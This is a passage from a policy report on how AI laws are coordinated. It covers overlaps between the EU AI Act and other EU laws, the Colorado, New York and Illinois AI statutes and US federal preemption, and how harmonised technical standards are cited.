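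Hacker also found that the drafters had handled banks well. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Implementation of the AI Act*, a summary of the study, explains that a bank's existing rules on internal organisation satisfy the AI Act's quality management requirements, provided the bank follows EU guidelines. The foundation suggests that the Commission or national supervisors could arrange similar substitutions in other sectors.

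Parliament's industry committee requested the most recent of these studies, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*. In it, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) examined data, platform and cybersecurity laws, along with the EU's general system for product rules. They found that an organisation using a high-risk system may need one impact assessment for fundamental rights under the AI Act and another for data protection under the GDPR, and that the two differ in scope, procedure and supervising authority. They also found that the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act match only in part. They concluded that many of the duties are reasonable individually, but that together they often produce "duplicative, inconsistent or unclear requirements" for the same firm.

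All four comparisons rest mainly on reading legal texts, which can show that two provisions cover the same system. Learning how many firms they affect, or how many hours the second assessment takes when the first is already on file, requires observing firms doing the work. No one could have done that for the high-risk rules, because they had not started to apply when these studies appeared and still haven't. So when Graux and colleagues write that such requirements deter uptake and delay products, they are making a plausible prediction. The counts are also a poor guide to seriousness, because the total of 35 counts a confusing term the same as a direct conflict.

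Desk studies of unfinished laws also go out of date quickly. CEPS published the study by Bogucki and colleagues on 14 September 2022. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act the next day and the AI Liability Directive two weeks later.

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a follow-up to Hacker's study, tried to add evidence from practice. The German AI Association opened its network to the researchers, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect*. Such evidence is closer to what legislators need, but firms reached through an industry association are not a representative sample, and until the high-risk duties apply, they can report only what they expect the duties to cost.

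### Saying that one law does not affect another

The simplest way to coordinate two laws is to write that one applies "without prejudice to" the other or "shall not affect" it. Without such a clause, courts apply the general principles that a later law prevails over an earlier one and a specific rule over a general one. These principles often give no clear answer for AI. The AI Act is later than the GDPR, but either could count as the more specific law when a firm trains a hiring system on personal data.

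Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR, except in two articles, one on correcting bias with sensitive data and one on reusing personal data in supervised trials. A firm therefore cannot cite the AI Act as an excuse for breaching data protection law. But a firm that has to satisfy both laws must still work out how many personal records are enough for a representative data set and few enough for the GDPR.

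Clauses of this kind are better at stopping people from reading a ban as a permission. The AI Act bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions. Bogucki and colleagues feared that these exceptions might allow uses that the EU's data protection rules for the police would otherwise forbid. Article 5(8) of the final Act provides that its bans do not affect prohibitions in other EU law, so a use that the AI Act permits can still be illegal under another EU law.

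### Letting compliance with one law count under another

A deeming clause goes further by treating anyone who meets the requirements of one law as having met a requirement of another. For example, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act does this for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, and Article 42(3) of the AI Act has included a matching clause since 2026.

The shortcut works only to the extent that the firm's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act also covers the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Those include protection against attacks specific to AI, such as planting false examples in the training data. The firm avoids a separate procedure, but it must still protect the system against these attacks and show that it has.

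Having the rule in two places creates a small risk. The mirror provision leaves out the rest of Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which determines which assessment procedure a product has to follow, so a reader who finds only the mirror will miss that. The mirror does refer back to the conditions in Article 12(1), so the two will stay consistent if legislators change those conditions.

A further weakness is that both clauses name Article 15 of the AI Act, which does not apply to Section B products such as the warehouse truck. The delegated acts will bring that article's requirements into machinery law, but compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act will not automatically count towards them. Truck makers would benefit from the shortcut only if the Commission wrote it again.

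A deeming clause, which treats compliance with one law as compliance with another, reflects a judgement that the two laws' requirements were close enough when the clause was drafted. If the law it accepts as equivalent later becomes laxer, the clause weakens the other law too. A drafter can limit this by naming the requirements that count as equivalent and setting a date to compare them again.

### Assigning products to a sector's own law

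A third method, used in the two sections of Annex I, is to list the sectors where another law takes over. A firm can then usually tell quickly which law covers its product. The method fails when the sector's law covers less than the drafter assumed.

Bogucki and colleagues report that in 2022 Parliament's health committee found that the Commission had drafted the AI Act as if the EU's medical devices regulation fully covered AI in health care. That regulation covers only products with an intended medical purpose, which leaves out apps for tracking medication and the administrative systems doctors use in hospitals. Excluding aviation from most of the Act raised a similar question about AI that monitors crowds at airports, which is as much a security matter as an aviation one.

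Imposing the AI requirements through sectoral law also takes a lot of work. For civil aviation, the AI Act required the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting detailed aviation rules. This duty didn't cover all the relevant powers, so the omnibus extended it to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. Even then, the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, which leaves it more freedom than a duty to apply them would.

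### Switching off duplicate requirements later

The 2026 amendment is more selective for the product laws that remain in Section A, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a sector's law already gives equivalent or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, provided the limit does not lower the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying the systems, requirements and conditions by 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk duties start for these products.

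Unlike a sector list, this approach lets the Commission remove a duplicate rule on a subject such as technical documentation while keeping the rule on training data. Deciding which rules are equivalent is difficult, however. Product safety laws deal mostly with physical injury. According to a recital in the omnibus itself, the AI Act covers risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and so complements the product laws "without duplicating them". If that is right, the Commission should find few rules to remove, but firms claim that the duplication is severe.

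Article 2(13) also does not address most of the overlaps in the four comparisons. It covers only AI in regulated products, so it does not help a recruitment firm that must comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR. It also has no provision for legislators later weakening the sector's law. Unless the delegated act deals with that, the exemption will continue after the reason for it has gone.

### Providing for either order of passage

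None of these techniques solves the problem of not knowing which bill will pass first, which left the machinery proposal with a blank in its definition. The standard tool for this in Canadian federal drafting is a coordinating amendment, a section of one bill that sets out what happens if another bill, identified by its number, also becomes law.

Suppose one bill adds the words "or automated system" to section 5 of a privacy act, while a second bill replaces section 5 entirely. If the second bill takes effect first, the words that the first was meant to amend no longer exist. A coordinating amendment in the first bill would typically replace the original amendment, in that case, with a version written for the new section 5. It also covers the case where both bills take effect on the same day, usually by treating one as having come first. If the second bill fails, the coordinating amendment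 has no effect and the law remains readable.

The machinery proposal could have used a similar clause, with a provisional definition of an AI system that applied until the AI law entered into force and that law's definition afterwards. This would not have settled every question about the truck, but the two laws would now share a definition of AI.

Coordinating amendments take work to maintain, because the drafter has to name provisions of a bill that other people are still amending and check them again after every committee stage. They also work best when two bills conflict in their wording. If the bills pursue opposite policies, politicians have to decide which should win.

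Legislators can avoid passing one law before another it depends on by putting both in one bill. Canada's Bill C-27 combined a proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with a new privacy law. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so the privacy law failed along with the AI law.

### Companion laws that never arrived

In January 2017 the Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation to replace the 2002 directive on electronic privacy, and meant it to apply from 25 May 2018, the same day as the GDPR. Parliament and the Council never agreed on a text. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal, because there was no prospect of agreement and newer laws had made it outdated.

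The AI Act's drafters cited the ePrivacy Directive, which was in force, rather than the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, which was never adopted. While the Act was still under negotiation, Bogucki and colleagues recommended changing it so that "compatible purpose", a concept from the proposed regulation, would apply explicitly to training AI. Had the negotiators done so, the Act's rules on training data would now refer to a law that does not exist. Drafters can avoid this problem by citing the existing law and letting a conversion clause in any replacement that passes redirect the reference.

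The loss of the AI Liability Directive did more harm, because people had counted on it to supply rules that the AI Act lacks. The AI Act sets duties for firms before and while they sell a system, but gives an injured person no claim for damages. The directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm. The presumption would have helped people who cannot look inside the system that harmed them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal too, again because it saw no prospect of agreement.

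Some questions about the AI Act depended on the planned liability rules. Bogucki and colleagues asked whether a firm that reports a serious incident, and so acknowledges a causal link between its system and the harm, has given a claimant enough to establish liability. They also noted that the Act assesses systems one at a time and misses dangers that arise when several low-risk systems interact, and suggested that the coming liability law might cover these. National courts now have to answer the first question under their own law, and the gap on interacting systems remains.

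One companion law, the new Product Liability Directive, did pass. It covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A worker injured by the warehouse truck can use it to claim compensation from the maker. It covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system has to sue under discrimination law or national rules on fault, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have provided.

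When a drafter leaves a protection to another bill, the first bill should still work if the other one fails. The safest course is to include a modest version of the missing rule, such as a right to obtain the system's logs in court, that lapses when the companion law starts to apply. Leaving the rule out is easier and may help a difficult bill pass, but someone should then record the gap, because nobody will be responsible for filling it if the companion bill fails.

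### Overlap as a deliberate choice

Legislators sometimes want laws to overlap. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* observes that each EU digital law had its own purpose, but also asks whether together they form a coherent system. A hiring system can break the GDPR because the firm had no right to use the applicants' data, and break the AI Act because it ranks women below equally qualified men. Correcting one fault would not correct the other. Having separate authorities also gives some protection if one regulator is slow or short of staff.

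Removing overlap between laws can also remove protection. The Commission kept most platform AI, such as recommendation systems and content moderation, off the AI Act's high-risk list because the Digital Services Act would deal with platforms. Bogucki and colleagues object that the risk assessments under that law do not specifically refer to the AI Act's checks, although both are meant to protect fundamental rights. They conclude that the attempt to avoid redundancy may have created gaps. The warehouse workers who lose the AI Act's right to be told about the camera system face a similar gap.

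Graux and colleagues argue, however, that the combined burden falls hardest on small European firms, since large multinationals can absorb it more easily. This is a fair concern, but much of the burden they describe is duplicated procedure, which legislators can reduce without giving up either protection. The study recommended that authorities recognise each other's assessments. The omnibus took a step in this direction by letting an organisation include parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment.

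Voss's question about double fines can have a similar answer. A recital of the omnibus calls on the AI Office and national authorities to take account of fines already imposed for the same conduct under other laws, so that the total stays proportionate. Recitals do not bind in the way articles do, so firms would be better protected if the rule were in an article.

An overlap between two laws is worth keeping if a product could satisfy one and still fail the other in a way that hurts someone. The truck's camera might pass a conventional machinery test with adults standing upright, yet miss a worker who is crouching or uses a wheelchair, because its training images included few such people. The AI Act's requirement for representative data is meant to prevent this failure, and it is one of the rules the Commission now has to write into machinery law.

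## Keeping state and federal AI laws aligned in the United States

The EU laws that overlapped on the warehouse truck all came from the same Commission, Parliament and Council, which could correct them together in the Digital Omnibus. In the United States, each of the fifty state legislatures can pass its own AI law at any time, no single body drafts for all of them, and Congress may later override the state laws.

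Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. Under the Constitution, a federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly forbid state rules on a subject, or "occupy the field" by regulating the subject so fully that courts conclude it has left the states no room. State drafters therefore have to allow for future federal laws that may never pass.

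### Colorado's first AI law never applied

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state law on AI and required firms to guard against discrimination when AI influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Polis complained of its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and he set up a working group to revise it. The law's requirements were due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators could not agree on substantive amendments in 2025, and in a special session that August they only postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

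In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general and xAI had jointly requested the order, so the judge had not ruled on the merits. The order also protects firms from enforcement of "any legislation replacing or amending" the act in that legislative session (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). No such legislation had been introduced when the court issued the order.

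Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May to replace the 2024 duties, which never bound anyone. FastDemocracy's bill tracker *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court intervenes.

### From "high-risk AI system" to "covered ADMT"

The 2024 act applied to a "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning one that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome.

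Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make or guide a decision about an individual. ADMT becomes "covered ADMT" when a firm uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and actually affects the outcome.

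Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants, but the recruiter reads every application and reaches her own conclusions. The 2024 act covered the software because the ranking could have altered the outcome. The employer can argue that the new law does not apply because the ranking did not affect the outcome.

The new term, ADMT, is wider in another respect. An AI system under the 2024 act had to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, while ADMT only has to compute one. A lender's fixed points formula could therefore count as ADMT even though it uses no machine learning.

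The duties changed more than the definitions. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, reports that the legislature removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Firms must now tell people when they use covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), explain an adverse decision within 30 days, let people correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

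A firm that had prepared for June 2026 had impact assessments that the state no longer required. If it had adopted a recognised risk management framework to gain the old law's presumption of reasonable care, that presumption no longer existed. It also had to review its software again, because a list of high-risk AI systems would include some tools that are not covered ADMT and omit others that are. Its documentation, notices and review procedures were still useful, since both laws require them in some form.

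The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises reviewing contracts with AI vendors immediately, because the new law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts. The legislature also reused the old section numbers. Subsection 9 of section 6-1-1701 used to define a high-risk AI system and now defines "employee", so a contract that defines high-risk systems by citing that subsection no longer makes sense unless a court reads the citation as referring to the old text.

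### How New York's law came to match California's

California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models rather than the firms that use AI to make decisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which used different definitions, in June 2025.

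Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole text and replaced it with one that closely follows California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

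| Provision | California SB 53 | New York as signed, December 2025 | New York as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same figure, plus compute costs above $100 million | Same as California |
| Developer with the most duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Defined by spending on compute | Same as California |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | Same as California |
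| Stolen model weights | An incident if death or injury results | An incident if the theft shows increased risk of critical harm | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

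The two laws now define an AI model, a foundation model, a frontier model and a critical safety incident in almost the same words. Copying the definitions was the natural way to match them because New York's constitution limits legislating by reference.

New York gave up some protection for the sake of uniformity. The first version of its law barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amended version does not. The legislature also adopted California's weak definition of an incident. Late in its own negotiations, California had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is therefore not by itself an incident in either state if it has not yet hurt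 anyone, even though the thief can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

New York's act still differs from California's in several ways. New York makes large developers file a statement every two years naming their main owners, and charges them for the cost of running the scheme. The act also lets the new office add reporting requirements by rule. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York's act does not. The 72-hour deadline matters most in practice because it starts as soon as a developer has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred.

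Copying also caused errors. The transparency section of California's act requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and a later section exempts those summaries from public records requests. New York moved the requirement to its reporting section, but its exemption still cites the transparency section. A court would probably work out what the legislature meant, but developers sending confidential material would prefer not to depend on that.

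The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, about a week before Hochul signed the amendment. During that week, duties that she and the legislature had already agreed to drop technically applied. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

If California changes its wording, perhaps after one of the annual reviews its law requires, New York's copy will stay the same, as any fixed reference would. The two laws can also come to mean different things without any amendment, because each state's officials and courts interpret the shared words separately.

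### Accepting compliance with a federal rule

Both states also allow for a future federal reporting duty. Under New York's federal-equivalence clause, the state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, provided the document is meant to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule meets the state's incident-reporting duty for as long as it follows that rule, but it must send the state a copy of each federal report. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks New York law.

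That last provision can make voluntary federal guidance binding on a developer that chooses to rely on it. The clause also covers a federal rule that is later weakened, because the office must revoke the designation once the rule stops meeting the conditions. It covers less fully a federal document that is suddenly rescinded, as Executive Order 14110 was. The developer stays protected until the office revokes the designation, even though there may be no federal standard left to meet. A sentence automatically reviving the state deadline on the day the federal rule ends would close this gap.

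Illinois, which in July 2026 became the third state with a frontier AI law, requires its state agency to designate equivalent federal rules, while New York lets its office choose whether to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois clause is also broader, covering risk mitigation and independent audits as well as incident reports. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have let a developer satisfy part of the law by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which deals with codes of practice, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. A revision to a European code could then have changed a developer's duties in Illinois.

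Colorado's new law contains a much weaker kind of equivalence. A lender can meet the state's notice duty with the notice required by federal credit law, but only if that notice "also satisfies" the state's requirements. The lender avoids sending a second letter but must still include everything Colorado requires. Insurers get more relief, because those already subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms automatically comply with the new law in their insurance business.

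### Giving way to federal law

A state can also write a clause that makes its own duty give way to federal law. The narrowest kind applies only where a firm cannot obey both laws. For example, if Colorado's disclosure rules conflict with federal health privacy law, the firm must follow the federal law and disclose what that law allows. The rest of the state duty still applies.

A broader clause would suspend a state duty whenever Congress regulates the same subject. It might read: "Section 4 has no effect while a federal statute requires the same developer to report the same incidents." Preemption may suspend the duty anyway, but with the clause, developers would know whether it applies without waiting for a lawsuit.

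If a clause ends a state reporting duty when federal law "occupies the field", courts may take years to decide whether that has happened, and a developer could stop reporting in the meantime based on its own interpretation. A safer clause names the federal duty that triggers it and the official who confirms that the federal duty has started. Suspending the state duty is also better than repealing it, because a suspended duty can return if Congress later drops the federal one.

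### Where federal preemption stands

No federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. The main attempts to override them by 29 November 2026 were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considers onerous. Such an order does not itself cancel a state law.

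In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but should keep their general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out the agency's reading of the law, which courts need not accept.

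Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored both of the main texts in Congress. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state laws for three years. More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove that restriction, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

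The second text, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July and is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says that section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering independent auditing and verification, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. States could still regulate firms that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws, so most of Colorado's new law would survive.

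"New" is ambiguous in that clause. It could mean obligations that states impose after the federal act passes, which would leave all three laws in force, or obligations beyond the federal ones, which would displace all three. The summary supports the second reading, but a court starts with the text. Listing the three statutes in the clause would remove the doubt, though it would not cover later state laws.

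The bill's definitions are close to the states' and sometimes broader. According to the summary, unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. A developer that counts as large under the federal test, which is based mainly on AI spending, might fall below the states' revenue threshold.

House leaders referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill tracker page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no later action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Democrats will then control the House. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would also set a floor, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over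 state preemption*.

A federal floor is easy to apply when two rules differ on a single measure. If Congress required incident reports within five days, the federal rule would preempt California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. A state law with lighter audits but stronger whistleblower protections than the federal law is harder to rank. A drafter who wants a floor has to specify whether courts should compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole, and who makes the initial decision.

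### Patchwork or experiment

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer releases one model for the whole country and should not have to satisfy dozens of legislatures. Trump has demanded one standard in place of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an "emerging patchwork". Illinois has added annual independent audits to California's approach, and each new state can add other requirements. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding state laws will take bipartisan legislation, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

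There is little evidence so far that frontier developers face a patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. A developer can meet the strictest requirement on each point, such as New York's deadline for incident reports. Developers must still deal with three state agencies, but they are among the richest companies in the world and can probably afford to.

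Firms that use AI have a stronger complaint, though Colorado's history suggests that differences between states are only part of the problem. Firms that prepared for Colorado's law were hurt when the state changed it, and the FRONTIER Act would leave such laws in place. A federal statute could change just as abruptly, and firms across the country would then have to prepare again.

The opposing argument is that states can try different rules and copy what works. New York adopted California's definitions within months, and Illinois built on them. The FRONTIER Act also uses much of the states' language, including the 10^26 threshold and the $1 billion damage figure.

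This shows that legislatures are learning from the text of each other's laws, but not yet from the results. New York's 72-hour deadline has not taken effect, so nobody knows whether it produces better reports than a 15-day one. Colorado replaced its impact assessments before any firm had to carry one out, so other states learned that industry disliked the requirement but not whether it reduced discrimination. States can learn from each other's results only if their laws stay in force long enough to produce them. A three-year freeze like the one in the June draft would have prevented that just as the first frontier AI laws were taking effect.

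## Pointing to technical standards

Most of the texts that AI laws refer to come from legislatures, governments or agencies, which answer to voters at least indirectly. Technical standards usually come from private bodies, which revise them on their own schedule and often charge for copies. The EU, US federal agencies and the US states decide in different ways which edition of a standard applies.

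### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The AI Act, for example, classifies software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. Article 15 requires such software to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure and no test. A harmonised standard can supply the test, though it must pass through several stages before it has any legal effect.

The European Commission starts by sending the European standards bodies a standardisation request, which identifies the legal requirements that the standards should cover. It sent the AI request to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards institutes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

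CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join it through their national institutes, and Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft. When the committee finishes a draft, the national institutes open it to public consultation. The committee works through the comments, the institutes vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result as a European standard, with EN before its number.

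A published standard creates a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act only after the Commission has found that it accurately reflects the Act and cited it in the Official Journal. If a firm then follows the standard, an authority that doubts the firm's hiring software has to prove that the software falls short. The firm may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with Article 15.

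The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to provisions of the Act, so following a standard on accuracy does not help a firm show that its training data were representative.

A drafter can also write the presumption too narrowly. The European Commission's request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system, and Article 40 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, set the same limit for high-risk systems. But the first standard the committee finished deals with quality management, which is the firm's duty under Article 17. A presumption clause should list the firm's duties as well as the requirements for the system if the legislator wants standards on both to count.

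Following an international standard does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity. Firms can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the AI Act requires. It asked for a new European standard instead.

### Dated citations inside a moving reference

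Article 40 refers to whatever harmonised standards the Commission has cited at the time, so it is a moving reference. But each citation is fixed to one edition by number and year, such as EN 18286:2026. If CEN publishes a new edition in 2029, the presumption of conformity stays with the old one until the Commission cites the new one.

That can take time. CEN revised its 2008 standard for gymnastic asymmetric bars, and the new edition is dated 2024. The European Commission (2026) published its decision on that edition on 27 April 2026. Until then, a manufacturer that had moved to the new edition, perhaps because it was safer, could not rely on it for the presumption.

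The Commission can also give firms time to switch to new standards. In June 2026 it replaced its list of standards for personal protective equipment. Some older references remain in effect until set withdrawal dates, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1279 on Harmonized Standards for Personal Protective Equipment*.

This arrangement answers much of the democratic objection to moving references, because a public authority decides whether and when each new edition counts. However, if a cited standard refers to a second standard without giving a year, the second can change without any decision by the Commission.

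Anyone writing a national law or a contract can also limit its references to standards the Commission has cited by using the phrase "harmonised standards cited under Article 40 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689". A reference to "EN 18286" with no year could include an edition that the Commission has refused to cite.

### What was ready by late 2026

By October 2026 the Commission had cited the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published the citation. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports where the other drafts, marked "prEN", stood on 10 July.

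| Standard | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | In July, consultation due to close on 16 July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In July, consultation due to close on 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In July, consultation due to close on 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In July, consultation due to close on 20 August 2026 |
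| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | In July, consultation finished and a new vote planned |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In July, with the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | In July, with the Commission; consultation expected in September |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as applying to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The standard helps the hiring-software firm organise its work, for example by assigning responsibility for testing. The standards on bias and data quality, which bear most directly on whether the software treats applicants fairly, were the furthest behind. Even if their consultation opened in September as planned, the committee would still have had to resolve the comments and the Commission would have had to assess the results, so citation before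 2027 was unlikely.

The delay began with the Commission's request, issued in May 2023 while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, which asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. The committee therefore began by writing technical detail for legal requirements that could still change, and the Commission later had to amend the request to fit the final Act. In 2024 the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, was still explaining what it expected in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), published one month before the original deadline, reported on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI and could describe only drafts of the standards.

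Standards bodies also take time to write standards, because national institutes have to reach broad agreement and most of the experts do the drafting alongside other jobs.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards also allowed publication straight after a successful consultation vote, without the usual final vote. This saves months but gives the national institutes one less chance to reject a poor text. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission again stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards" at the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen. By then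 the Commission was already preparing to postpone the high-risk duties.

### Common specifications as a fallback

The Commission does not have to wait for standards bodies indefinitely. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it can write common specifications itself, through an implementing act, if the standards bodies

- refuse its request,
- miss the deadline,
- deliver standards that do not follow the request, or
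- deal inadequately with fundamental rights.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can adopt common specifications only if no harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal covers the requirement and it expects none within a reasonable time. Firms that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity as firms that follow harmonised standards.

Common specifications put more pressure on firms than harmonised standards do, because a firm that departs from a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Article 41 also prevents overlap by requiring the Commission to repeal the specifications, or the relevant parts, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

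The EU is now giving many other product laws a similar fallback. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains a compromise between the negotiators that amends about twenty laws, including those on lifts, radio equipment and machinery. Its recitals describe common specifications as an "exceptional fall-back solution" for cases where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, and following them remains "purely voluntary". As a last resort, the Commission may write specifications without first requesting a standard if international standards bodies will not cooperate and European bodies therefore cannot adopt their standards. The power is temporary because the EU plans to revise its general law on standardisation. The Commission must also publish information about outside contractors who help with the drafting.

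This compromise does not amend the AI Act, so a manufacturer of lifts with AI safety components could have to follow two sets of rules on common specifications. It could depart freely from the specifications for the lift, but would have to justify departing from those for the AI component.

Machinery is on the list, so once the Commission has written the AI requirements into machinery law, that law's rules will also govern any common specifications for the warehouse truck's camera system.

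### Naming one edition in US federal rules

US federal agencies also rely on private standards through incorporation by reference, which makes a document legally part of a regulation without printing it there. Under the Office of the Federal Register's rules (1 CFR part 51), incorporation is "limited to the edition of the publication that is approved", so it does not cover later revisions. An agency that wanted to require ISO/IEC 42001 would have to name the 2023 edition and explain how the public can get a copy.

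A fixed reference to one edition of a standard makes the text certain, but the agency has to amend its regulation to adopt each new edition, normally after publishing a proposal and considering comments.

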